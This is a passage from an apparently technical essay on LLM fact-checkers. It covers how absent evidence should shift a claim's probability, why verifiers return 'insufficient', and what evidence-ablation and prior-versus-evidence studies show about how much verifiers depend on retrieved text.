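The probability that a claim is true after the check also depends on the odds before it. If a claim starts out 85% likely to be true, silence lowers this to 32% for the famous subject and 84% for the charity. In the earlier scenario for LLMpedia, with 85% of the claims true, *s_T* is 0.20 and *s_F* is 0.92, so an "insufficient" verdict lowers the probability that a claim is true from 85% to 55%. If the scenario is roughly right, Wikipedia's silence counts considerably against a claim even when the subject is fairly obscure.

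#### The search and the stray find

Wallach uses the same ratio upside down, so that a larger number means a stronger case against the claim that people lived at a site. Let α be the chance that archaeologists detect a trace if one is there, and *q* the chance that a stray trace ended up at a site where nobody lived. If every inhabited site contains traces, then

*s_F* / *s_T* = (1 − α*q*) / (1 − α).

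With *q* at 0.1, a search that detects only a tenth of the traces gives a ratio of 1.1, which is typical of looking for rare fossils. Searching the surface of a field on foot, with α at 0.2, gives about 1.2, and an excavation with α at 0.8 gives almost 5. If the odds start even, finding nothing lowers the chance that people lived there to 48%, 45% and 18% respectively.

A grounding check depends on its search in the same way. Suppose a poor search of the same corpus halves the chance of finding a statement or a contradiction about the famous subject. This raises *s_T* from 0.05 to 0.525 and *s_F* from 0.60 to 0.80. Finding nothing is then much weaker evidence against the claim, which has a 40% chance of being true instead of 8%.

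Archaeologists also sometimes disregard a positive find because it may be a stray trace. Excavators in the Araba valley found camel bones in substantial quantities only in layers from the last third of the 10th century BC onwards. They also found one fragment in an older layer, but didn't consider it enough to change their date for the camel's arrival. A verifier that finds one obscure page about the French president's Olympic medal will probably answer "supported". The lack of any mention in the better-known articles may be stronger evidence than that page, but a three-label check cannot express this.

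### Hard cases

All the values in this table are invented too, and each row starts from even odds.

| Claim | *s_T* | *s_F* | *s_T* / *s_F* | Chance true after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer won a Nobel Prize | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A village held a meeting, and nobody publishes minutes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 49% |
| A village held a meeting, and the council publishes minutes | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9% |
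| A company is hiding a fault that nobody would reveal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% |
| A minor botanist once taught in Leiden | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 46% |
| The village bridge is still standing | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.50 | 90% |

A real Nobel Prize would appear in every biography of the engineer and in the official list of laureates, so its absence from them counts against the claim, even though sources will rarely contradict an invented prize.

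The village meeting shows that a small subject can have excellent coverage of one kind of fact. If the council puts its minutes online and the search can reach them, a meeting's absence from the minutes is good evidence that it didn't happen. Without the minutes, finding no mention of the meeting is almost worthless as evidence.

Silence isn't evidence about the hidden fault, because the sources would look the same whether or not the fault existed. It can be evidence when a newspaper accuses the company and the company doesn't reply. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models such cases with probabilities, observes that people commonly take a failure to deny an unflattering claim as a sign that it is true. The model relates this to a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and outside constraints on what it can say. If a guilty company would stay silent 80% of the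 time and an innocent one 30%, silence raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 73%. If lawyers tell every accused company to say nothing, the two rates of silence become nearly equal and silence is no longer useful evidence.

For an obscure detail like the botanist's job in Leiden, the final probability depends almost entirely on the starting odds. If only 30% of such details from a given model are true, finding no mention of the job lowers the chance only to 27%. A detailed biography of the botanist would help far more than a page of denials. If the biography lowered *s_T* to 0.20, its failure to mention the job would reduce a 50% chance to 17%.

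Silence supports the claim that the bridge is standing, because a collapse would be in the news and nobody reports that a bridge is standing. Victoria used the same reasoning about war, where a lack of reports supports the claim that there is peace.

### The rule in the LLMpedia prompt

In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski do not let silence refute a claim. They instruct their verifier to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not mention something. A refutation needs a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding year. They also give the verifier three worked examples. If it still answers "refuted" but its explanation contains a phrase like "does not mention", the program that reads the verdicts changes the answer to "insufficient". This happened to 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts.

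Saeed and Razniewski argue that without the rule, a naive verifier would confuse a missing statement with a contradiction and inflate the share of false claims. In their random sample, counting every silence as a refutation would have raised the refuted share from 1.2% to almost 32%. Much of that silence may be due to the small amount of text checked, since the check uses only one Wikipedia page, or at most three web pages, for each subject. Basing refutations on positive statements also makes them easy to audit, because a person can read the sentence that contradicts the claim. Even with the rule, the human annotator agreed least often with the "refuted" verdicts, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to the difficulty of telling a contradiction from an omission.

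For well-covered subjects, though, the rule discards useful information. Suppose gpt-5-mini had written that Vannevar Bush, the engineer in the encyclopedia's first article, won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He didn't, but an article about him has little reason to say so, and the verdict would probably be "insufficient". The list of laureates would disprove the claim, but the check wouldn't retrieve it because it searches only for the subject's name. If the model had added that Bush won in 1945, the false claim would be easier to catch, because a page stating that Wolfgang Pauli alone received that year's prize would count as a contradiction.

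The prompt also requires the verifier to name the type of error behind each refutation. One type is a fabricated entity, something that does not exist. The rule allows this type only if a source positively indicates that the thing doesn't exist. Sources do this for famous hoaxes, but not for a school that a model has just made up.

It is unclear how often this matters. In a separate test, Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write articles on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects in English Wikipedia, which Wikipedia covers about as well as it covers any. Wikipedia still neither supported nor refuted 13.3% of the claims. Some of these must be true but minor details that no editor thought worth including, because even a long article on a famous person omits most of that person's life. Others may be claims that the article would surely have included if they were true. *s_T* therefore depends on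 the claim as well as the subject, and a single label doesn't distinguish these two kinds of claim.

A better rule would keep "refuted" for contradictions but divide the "insufficient" claims by whether the source would normally have stated them. The Nobel claim would then get a warning, but the claim about the botanist's job in Leiden wouldn't. Deciding what a source would normally state is difficult because a verifier would have to rely on the model's own knowledge, which is probably least reliable on obscure subjects, and a mistake could discredit a true claim. It would be safer to begin with facts for which a complete list exists, such as prizes, heads of state and registered charities, and not count silence against other claims.

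### Estimating coverage

Applying the rule to real claims requires estimates of *s_T* and *s_F*. The simplest measure of coverage is whether the corpus has a page on the subject, which Saeed and Razniewski recorded throughout their audit. They also found that a subject is more likely to have a page if several models independently chose to write about it. Wikipedia had pages for 94.0% of the subjects that three different models had all chosen, compared with 70.6% to 72.4% of subjects sampled from each model's encyclopedia separately. But a page may omit the fact in question, so this measure gives only a rough idea of *s_T*.

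Completeness and cardinality assertions are more precise because they concern particular kinds of fact, but somebody has to make them and keep them current. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* also covers relative recall, a family of looser measures that do not compare a knowledge base with everything true in the world. One of them compares it with another reference work instead. The survey noted in 2023 that research on completeness had not yet used language models, although it expected them to affect the field.

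Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method can estimate how complete a record is. Suppose a council calendar lists 40 village events from last year and the newspaper reported 30, with 12 in both. The newspaper covered 12 of the calendar's 40 events, or 30%. If it also covered 30% of all events, there were about 100, and the calendar lists 40% of them. This works only if the two sources are independent. If reporters find stories in the calendar, the overlap might be 24, which would lower the estimated total to 50 and make the calendar seem to list 80% of events. This error is especially likely with small organisations because reporters often start from the organisation's own website.

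The most direct method is to run the check on claims whose truth is already known. Someone could take 200 facts from a printed local yearbook and count how many the sources don't mention. That share is an estimate of *s_T*. But facts that nobody wrote down can't be in the yearbook, so the estimate will tend to be too low and make silence look like stronger evidence than it is.

To estimate *s_F*, the tester needs false claims. Changing dates and names in true sentences is an easy way to make them, but sources contradict such errors unusually often. False claims that models wrote and people identified by hand would give a more realistic estimate.

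## Telling missing evidence from evidence the system missed

An "insufficient" verdict counts against a claim only if the check would probably have found and recognised evidence for the claim if it were true. Sometimes the corpus lacks the evidence or the search misses it. Even when the search succeeds, the verifier may not accept the evidence, or a rule may change the verifier's answer afterwards. These failures need different fixes, since improving the search doesn't help when the verifier already has the right page.

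### What makes evidence sufficient

To tell these failures apart, someone has to judge whether a set of passages is enough to settle a claim. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition for questions. The retrieved text is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given what the text contains. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. A person or a model can therefore apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

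The reader may combine up to four facts from the text but may not add connections that the text lacks. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it would be if the text added that all of her children were born there. Ambiguous text can also be insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish the country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a mention of Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes clear that it's France.

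A grounding check tests whether a claim is true, so evidence is sufficient if it either supports or refutes the claim. The newspaper report about the charity is relevant to the claim about the grant but not sufficient. The charity's website is sufficient for the claim about 400 patients, even if the charity has exaggerated the number.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) stress in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a claim can be labelled "insufficient" only relative to a particular set of evidence. That is why the verdict on the charity's founding year changed when the search missed the register.

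Joren and colleagues also tested whether a model can apply their definition. They labelled 115 questions with retrieved text by hand, choosing difficult cases in which the text often mentioned the right person or place without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and 87% without the example. Checking only whether the text contained the known correct answer matched 81%. With the example, the model is accurate enough to sort thousands of questions, but about one label in fourteen will be wrong.

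### Noticing that something is missing

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, were the first to test whether verifiers notice when part of the evidence has been removed. They took claims with complete evidence from three datasets and kept those that three small verifiers all judged correctly. A program then deleted from the evidence either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause, leaving the text grammatical. For example, one claim dates the film *Colombiana* to 1 October 2001, but the evidence gives 1 October 2011. If the program deletes the year from the evidence, the evidence no longer contradicts the claim.

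Human annotators then judged whether the shortened evidence was still enough. In 1,000 cases where all three verifiers had switched to "insufficient", the annotators agreed 972 times. In another 1,000 cases where all three had kept their original verdict, the annotators found essential information missing 430 times. An "insufficient" verdict from these verifiers was therefore much more reliable than a decisive one. When all three verifiers judged the remaining evidence sufficient, the annotators disagreed in 69% of cases where a whole sentence had been removed and 26% of cases where a smaller part had been removed. The verifiers detected 63% of missing dates but only 21% of missing adverbs.

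Atanasova and colleagues found that adding shortened evidence to the training data raised scores on the test by up to 17.8 points and on ordinary fact-checking by up to 2.6 points.

But the training examples have to be realistic, because a verifier can learn to recognise missing evidence without learning to recognise evidence that is present but insufficient. Many datasets need passages for their "insufficient" claims, and their builders may use an empty field, a random passage or a near miss, which is a related passage that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu and colleagues trained the same small verifier on each kind, using claims about scientific findings. The version trained on a fixed "no evidence" marker recognised that marker perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient, usually answering "supported". Training on random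 passages raised the success rate to 22%, and training on near misses raised it to 69%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled near misses well without special training, but its performance also collapsed when Qiu and colleagues trained it only on the marker.

#### Correct answers from insufficient text

Larger models can be right even when the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues used their rater to sort questions from three benchmarks by whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them. Leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. The researchers attribute most of these correct answers to what the models had learned in training. In other cases, the text supplied one missing link and the model filled in the rest, or the model guessed correctly between two options. In a few cases, the rater had made a mistake. A correct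 verdict is therefore weak evidence that the search worked, particularly in fact-checking, where a claim is in effect a yes-or-no question and a guess has a fair chance of being right.

Retrieved text also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that drop is appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text was insufficient, instead of abstaining as they should have.

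### A label that depends on the corpus

FEVER's annotators labelled a claim "not enough information" if they could not settle it from Wikipedia, so the label doesn't show whether other sources contain evidence. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first looks for facts in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and searches the web if those facts don't settle the claim. The system often found evidence for claims that FEVER's annotators had labelled "not enough information".

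The researchers drew 150 of these claims at random and asked two graduate students whether the evidence justified the system's verdict. In over 70% of cases, at least one student said it did. This suggests that many of the claims can be settled, but it doesn't mean that 70% of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are out of date. The sample contained only claims for which the system had already found something, and one favourable judgement was enough to count. Agreement between the students was modest, with a kappa of 0.385, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

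The instructions for the web stage also made the model choose between "supported" and "refuted", so it would have given one of those verdicts even when the evidence was poor. The 70% also combines evidence from DBpedia with evidence from the web. A fact found on the web may have been outside FEVER's corpus, while one found in DBpedia may have been in Wikipedia all along, where the original annotators missed it.

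Labels can be wrong even for a fixed set of passages. Qiu and colleagues had people review 250 cases that their selection rules had marked as related but insufficient. About 11% were mislabeled, often because the passage did support or refute the claim.

### Following the evidence from corpus to verdict

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through every step of a checking system. They took 100 claims from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a sequel with claims written to trip up verifiers. The other 100 came from AVeriTeC, a dataset that pairs real claims investigated by professional fact-checkers with evidence from the web.

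For each claim, a search returns up to 40 passages, and the system selects at most eight for the verifier to read. The verifier, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, gives a verdict and marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. The system then applies four fixed rules to the verifier's reply, which can change a decisive verdict to "insufficient".

The researchers first made the search almost trivial by building small corpora from the annotators' own evidence, with 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and up to ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still gave the wrong verdict on 78 of the 293 claims.

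In 34 cases the correct label was "supported" or "refuted" and the system answered "insufficient". The packets contained the complete evidence in 33 of these cases, although the final verdicts alone could suggest that the search had failed. The verifier itself abstained on 15 of those 33 claims. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a rule then overturned.

#### The 18 overturned verdicts

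One rule requires the verifier to have marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier read a sentence stating that the holiday honours them, concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, and then entered "supported" as its verdict. It had marked no passage as supporting the claim, so the rule changed the verdict to "insufficient". The same happened with four other claims. A rule that corrected the verdict to match the marked passages would have produced the right label all five times.

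Another rule triggers a second review when a claim seems to report what somebody said. Across all the claims, it blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One of the claims was that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria, and the rule had misclassified "states" as a verb of speech.

Only 10 of the 18 overturned verdicts were correct. In the other eight, the verifier had been wrong too, so the rule replaced one error with another, arguably safer one. Across all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions. The net loss came entirely from AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

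#### The 15 abstentions

It is harder to say that the verifier was wrong to abstain. In one case, Wikipedia describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and FEVER's annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. The verifier abstained. A film can be both science fiction and horror, so LLMpedia's rule that a refutation needs a logically incompatible statement would support the abstention.

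In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fake news site. The fact-checkers treated that as a refutation, but the verifier did not, on the grounds that no passage addressed the event itself. Four more cases needed a calculation or a judgement, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort the cases into these types, and nobody checked the sorting independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

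In this study, "complete evidence" means evidence that satisfied the annotators. A stricter reader could call some of it insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which doesn't let the reader add missing connections. Some of the 15 abstentions are therefore disagreements about how much inference is allowed.

They also occur in more than one model. The researchers gave identical packets to ten verifiers from eight model families, using an earlier version of the instructions and no rule about reported speech. Most of these verifiers were newer than the models Joren and colleagues tested. Depending on the verifier, between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with a decisive label still ended as "insufficient". Of the 476 such results across all ten verifiers, 391 were the verifiers' own answers and 85 came from rules. The 9-billion-parameter model had the fewest, with 17, ten of which came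 from rules. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model had 28. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten verifiers ended with this result. Nobody had traced the evidence in these packets, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

### What changed with the full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same system on the full collections. The collection for the Wikipedia claims had 20.8 million passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own archive of web documents, 72,768 in all. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The table breaks down the correct verdicts by dataset label.

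| Dataset and label | Correct, small corpora | Correct, full collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, insufficient | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, insufficient | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| AVeriTeC, supported or refuted | 59 of 87 | 34 of 87 |
| AVeriTeC, insufficient or conflicting | 6 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

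The whole loss on Wikipedia comes from claims labelled "insufficient". These claims were easy with the small corpora, which contained nothing about the subjects of 39 of the 65. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, so the verifier received related text and usually drew a conclusion from it. Of its 51 errors on the 65 claims, 48 were decisive verdicts and three were technical failures.

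The results from the small corpora support this explanation. The system made one error on the 39 claims for which the corpus had nothing on the subject, and 15 on the other 26, for which the corpus contained sentences belonging to a similar claim. Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness with near misses. The system's good score on "insufficient" claims in the small corpora therefore mostly reflected how empty those corpora were.

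Another possible explanation is that some of the new verdicts are right and the labels are wrong. FEVER's annotators could search beyond the pages they were first shown, but they could not read all of Wikipedia. The students in the study by Kolli and colleagues also found evidence for some of these claims convincing. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the extra decisive verdicts. Reviewing the 48 would help settle this. Until then, the drop in accuracy is an upper limit on how much worse the system became, at least for these claims.

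The verifier received the complete annotated evidence for 127 of the 128 Wikipedia claims with decisive labels when using the small corpora, but for only 109 when using the full collection. Yet it gave 101 correct verdicts both times. This result needs careful interpretation, because other passages may have been just as good, or the verifier may have relied on its own knowledge, as the models in the study by Joren and colleagues often did.

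The same verifier thus sometimes withheld a verdict when the evidence was complete and sometimes gave one when the text was only related to the claim. Making it give verdicts more readily would reduce the first kind of error and probably increase the second.

#### Where AVeriTeC's evidence went

On AVeriTeC, most of the loss was on claims with decisive labels, and the evidence for these claims often did not reach the system. Among the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, only 39 had every cited page in their archive, and the search returned all the cited pages for only six. The next table counts the wrong verdicts on claims with annotated evidence in all three datasets.

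| Last place where the complete evidence was present | Errors, small corpora | Errors, full collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere, because the corpus lacked some of it | 0 | 37 |
| The corpus, but not the search results | 0 | 28 |
| The search results, but not the packet | 2 | 3 |
| The packet | 56 | 20 |
| Not classified, because of a technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small corpora, 90% of these errors happened after the system had retrieved the evidence, whereas with the full collections, 72% happened when the evidence was missing from the corpus or the search results. The missing evidence didn't necessarily cause those errors, though. The system gave correct verdicts on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a missing page, presumably because another page was good enough or the verifier could judge the claim without retrieved evidence. On the 39 claims with every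 cited page available, correct verdicts still fell from 26 with the small corpora to 13 with the archives. The small corpora contained the annotators' short answers, while the archives contained raw web text, in which the decisive passage is harder to find and interpret.

More searching did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried an agent that chose its own searches and used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 additional Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference well within the margin of error. Its packets also contained the complete evidence less often than those from a single search.

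### Scores in the AVeriTeC competition

Other systems have done even worse on "insufficient" claims. In a 2025 competition, seven teams checked 1,000 new AVeriTeC claims with models that could run on a single graphics card. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that no team scored above 0.10 out of 1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or above 0.06 on those labelled "conflicting evidence". The best scores were 0.27 on supported claims and 0.40 on refuted ones.

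The scoring explains part of this. A correct verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence, so the score depends on both searching and judging. The two difficult labels were also rare, at 4.2% and 1.7% of the claims. Some teams never predicted them, which lowers the score only slightly when 72% of the claims are refuted.

Another test in the same study better separates the systems' verdicts from their retrieval. People read samples of the evidence the systems had retrieved and judged it themselves. When they found the evidence insufficient, the systems had agreed only 24% of the time, and had instead answered "refuted" in 41% of cases and "supported" in 30%. The sample was small, but the systems showed the same tendency to draw conclusions from inadequate evidence as in the Wikipedia results.

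### Tracing an "insufficient" verdict

Finding out why a system answered "insufficient" requires the search results, the packet, the verifier's original reply and the final verdict. If these were saved, four steps are enough in most cases.

1. Read the packet before looking at the verifier's reply, and decide whether it settles the claim. Write down which inferences are allowed, such as whether a satirical origin refutes a story. If two readers disagree, record the case as disputed.
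2. If the packet settles the claim, compare the verifier's own verdict with the final one. If the verifier answered "insufficient", it is the cause. If it gave a decisive verdict, a rule changed it.
3. If the packet doesn't settle the claim, "insufficient" was the right verdict on that packet. Read the remaining search results, then search the corpus again with other names, spellings and questions. If the evidence turns up, the search or the selection of passages failed.
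4. If it doesn't, look outside the corpus. A document there that settles the claim reveals a gap in the corpus. If there is no such document either, the cause stays open.

Starting with the packet is best because a rule may be right to overturn a verdict. If the verifier answered "supported" without evidence and a rule overturned that answer, the rule worked correctly, and the cause is in the search or the corpus. If the packet settled the claim but the verifier's decisive verdict was wrong, as with Labor Day, both the verifier and the rule need review.

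Suppose the final verdict on the charity's founding year in the invented example is "insufficient". The register entry gives the year as 2026, so each cause is easy to recognise.

| What the saved records show | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| The entry is in the packet, and the verifier answered "insufficient" | The verifier |
| The entry is in the packet, and the verifier answered "refuted" | A rule |
| The entry is in the corpus but not in the packet | A failed search |
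| The entry is in the public register but not in the corpus | A gap in the corpus |

The second step is worth repeating a few times. When Pavlíček and colleagues resent identical requests to the verifier, it changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims with the small corpora, and on 32 in a similar test with the full collections. An abstention that disappears on the next run is a sign that the verifier is unstable, and is little help in judging the evidence.

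The third step is the least certain, because the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how thorough it was. Akhtar and colleagues report a test on 20 AVeriTeC claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for only six, searching with questions written by a model found it for nine, and searching with questions written by annotators found it for 16. Searching with a long list of queries, based partly on the annotators' questions and answers, found it for 19.

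Suppose there is an even chance that the corpus contains the evidence. If a search that finds 6 in 20 pieces of existing evidence returns nothing, there is still a 41% chance that the evidence is there. For a search that finds 19 in 20, the chance is about 5%. A real checker doesn't have the annotators' answers, and its search success rate will usually fall somewhere between these two. Trying the same search on a few dozen facts known to be in the corpus would give a better estimate of that rate, provided those facts are about as obscure as the claim.

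## What a verifier does when its evidence is removed or poor

Even when a verifier has the right page, it can reach the right verdict from what it learned in training instead of from the page. Researchers therefore test for evidence dependence by removing the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

In the charity example, deleting the register entry from the packet should change the verdict on the founding year from "refuted" to "insufficient". A verifier that still returns "refuted" isn't relying on the entry. Such a verifier may often be right about famous subjects, but it can only guess about a charity that opened after its training ended.

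### Taking the evidence away in rounds

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, built a test for verifiers that cite their evidence. The verifier reads a claim and a list of numbered sentences, then returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relies on. The test continues in rounds:

1. Delete the sentences that the verifier cited.
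2. Ask for a new verdict on the same claim, using only the remaining sentences.
3. Delete whatever the verifier cited this time and ask again, up to four removals in all.

Llama 3 8B answers "supported" for the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and cites sentence 1. Without that sentence, the model may still answer "supported" and either cite sentence 7, which doesn't support the claim, or cite nothing. In later rounds, verifiers often cite sentence numbers that don't exist.

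The datasets label every claim in the test as supported or refuted. Let *a_0* be the share of claims on which the verifier gives that label at the start, and *a_1* the share after the first removal. Then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a_1* / *a_0*.

Llama-3.1-8B starts with an accuracy of 83.08% on FEVER and has a sensitivity of 43.79%, so its accuracy after the first removal is 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379), or about 47%. This is the share of claims on which the model still gives the original label without the sentences it had cited. Calling it "accuracy" is odd, since the best verdict on the remaining text is usually "insufficient".

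Deng and colleagues also report the relative drop after the fourth removal. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Verifier on FEVER | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | Original label after one removal | After four removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 43.79% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91% | 39% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19% | 66.95% | 27% | 4% |
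| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15% | 20% | 1% |

The most accurate of these verifiers, GPT-4o-mini, is among the least sensitive. Llama's sensitivity is similar on three other datasets, which cover claims about science, climate and COVID-19, and ranges from 37% to 48%. When a verifier changes its verdict, it nearly always abstains. Direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" averaged at most 2.98% for any model and dataset.

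#### Why verdicts survive

Deng and colleagues attribute the verdicts that didn't change largely to the models' own knowledge, but some of the evidence may still have been in the text. The test deletes the sentences the verifier cited, which aren't always the ones that settled the claim. In the first round, Llama cited 69% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so nearly a third were still there when it answered again. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that annotators don't mark every useful sentence either.

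The later rounds help separate these explanations. Gemini gave the original label for 20% of claims after one removal and 1% after four. If those verdicts had come from memory, deleting more sentences should have made little difference, so much of the 20% probably came from leftover evidence, though an almost empty text may also be easier to recognise as insufficient. Llama still gave the original label for 27% of claims after four removals, when most of the useful sentences should have gone, so memory is a better explanation for its verdicts.

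Some surviving verdicts are also guesses, and a claim's wording can make guessing easier. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of AVeriTeC claims, with no evidence. It chose the correct label out of four 55.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for random choice.

Deng and colleagues looked for more direct signs in Llama's internal state that it was answering from memory. They recorded that state just before the model answered, once with the evidence and once with the claim alone, then measured whether deleting evidence moved it towards the claim-only state. It did on three of the four datasets. On scientific claims, however, the average alignment rose only from 0.427 to 0.456, where 1 would mean movement in exactly that direction. These results fit their explanation but don't show how many verdicts came from memory.

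### Training with and without the evidence

The same researchers then trained verifiers to abstain when the evidence disappears. Their method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), turns each FEVER claim into two training examples. The first contains the full text, and the right answer is the dataset's verdict with its evidence. The second leaves out the evidence sentences, and the right answer is "insufficient" with no citation. Training minimises

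−log *P*(verdict, evidence | claim, full text) − log *P*(insufficient, no evidence | claim, shortened text).

The first term penalises the model for missing the right verdict when it has the evidence, and the second penalises it for keeping a verdict when the evidence is removed. Any evidence left in the text would undermine the second term, so three other models first search each text for evidence sentences that the annotators overlooked. REAL treats a sentence as evidence if the annotators marked it or most of these models select it.

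The result is a striking contrast between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training on FEVER | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | Original label after one removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with evidence always present | 96.18% | 10.75% | 86% |
| REAL, with and without evidence | 95.66% | 99.06% | 1% |

The two verifiers would score almost the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but when their cited evidence was removed, the first kept its original label for 86% of the claims and the second for only 1%. Leftover evidence can't explain this gap, because both versions initially cited about 85% of the annotated evidence. The gap came from the training examples with deleted evidence. When Deng and colleagues dropped those examples but kept the extra evidence sentences, sensitivity fell to 10.80%. REAL also raised the sensitivity of Qwen-2.5-7B from 59.95% to 99.04%.

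Part of the contrast comes from the choice of baseline, though. Deng and colleagues left out all claims that the datasets label "insufficient", so ordinary training included no examples of abstaining. It's not surprising that Llama rarely abstained afterwards. FEVER contains many such claims, and a version of Llama also trained on them would have been a harder baseline.

Leaving those claims out also makes it hard to tell whether REAL abstains too readily. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the REAL version of Llama first cited 73% of the annotated evidence. Over a quarter was still in the text after the first removal, but the model gave the original label for only 7% of the claims. Some of the remaining sentences wouldn't settle a claim alone. The model may also have learned to recognise a text with a sentence missing, much as the verifier trained on a "no evidence" marker learned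 to recognise the marker. Claims that never had sufficient evidence would be a good test of this.

REAL lowers accuracy on some texts. On Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of separate sentences from several Wikipedia articles, adding the examples with deleted evidence lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.79% to 74.86%. The share of correct verdicts that also cited at least one annotated sentence fell by six points, so the model lost some well-grounded verdicts, and perhaps also some that had come from memory. On the other three datasets the loss was at most about two points.

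The experiments show that a verifier can be accurate without depending on its evidence, and that training can change how much it depends on that evidence. They cover small or inexpensive models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, so we can't infer from them how strongly the best current models depend on evidence.

### When the evidence disagrees with the verifier

Deleting sentences doesn't show how a verifier responds to a document that contradicts its prior verdict, the one it gives before seeing any evidence. To test that, the tester needs to know the prior verdict. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), that collects prior verdicts by asking about each claim repeatedly with no documents. The verifier counts as confident about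 a claim if every run gives the same verdict, and as uncertain otherwise. The prior verdict can also be right or wrong, which makes four possible states.

If the prior verdict is wrong, the verifier then receives genuine evidence. The correction rate is the share of these claims on which it switches to the right verdict. If the prior verdict is right, the verifier receives falsified evidence. The persistence rate is the share of these claims on which it keeps the right verdict. GPT-4o wrote the falsified evidence by replacing names and other details or by changing the overall meaning.

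| State before the evidence | Evidence shown | Rate | DeepSeek-v3 | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | Falsified | Persistence | 71.70% | 29.95% |
| Uncertain but right | Falsified | Persistence | 44.05% | 33.00% |
| Confident but wrong | Genuine | Correction | 40.75% | 30.80% |
| Uncertain and wrong | Genuine | Correction | 66.99% | 40.16% |

DeepSeek-v3 was more likely to change an uncertain verdict than a confident one, whichever kind of evidence it saw. That is sensible, but it still kept nearly 60% of its confident errors after reading evidence against them. Llama3-8B corrected only 31% of its confident errors after reading genuine evidence, and it also abandoned 70% of its confident correct verdicts after reading false evidence.

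Sun and colleagues combine the two rates in a margin:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1.

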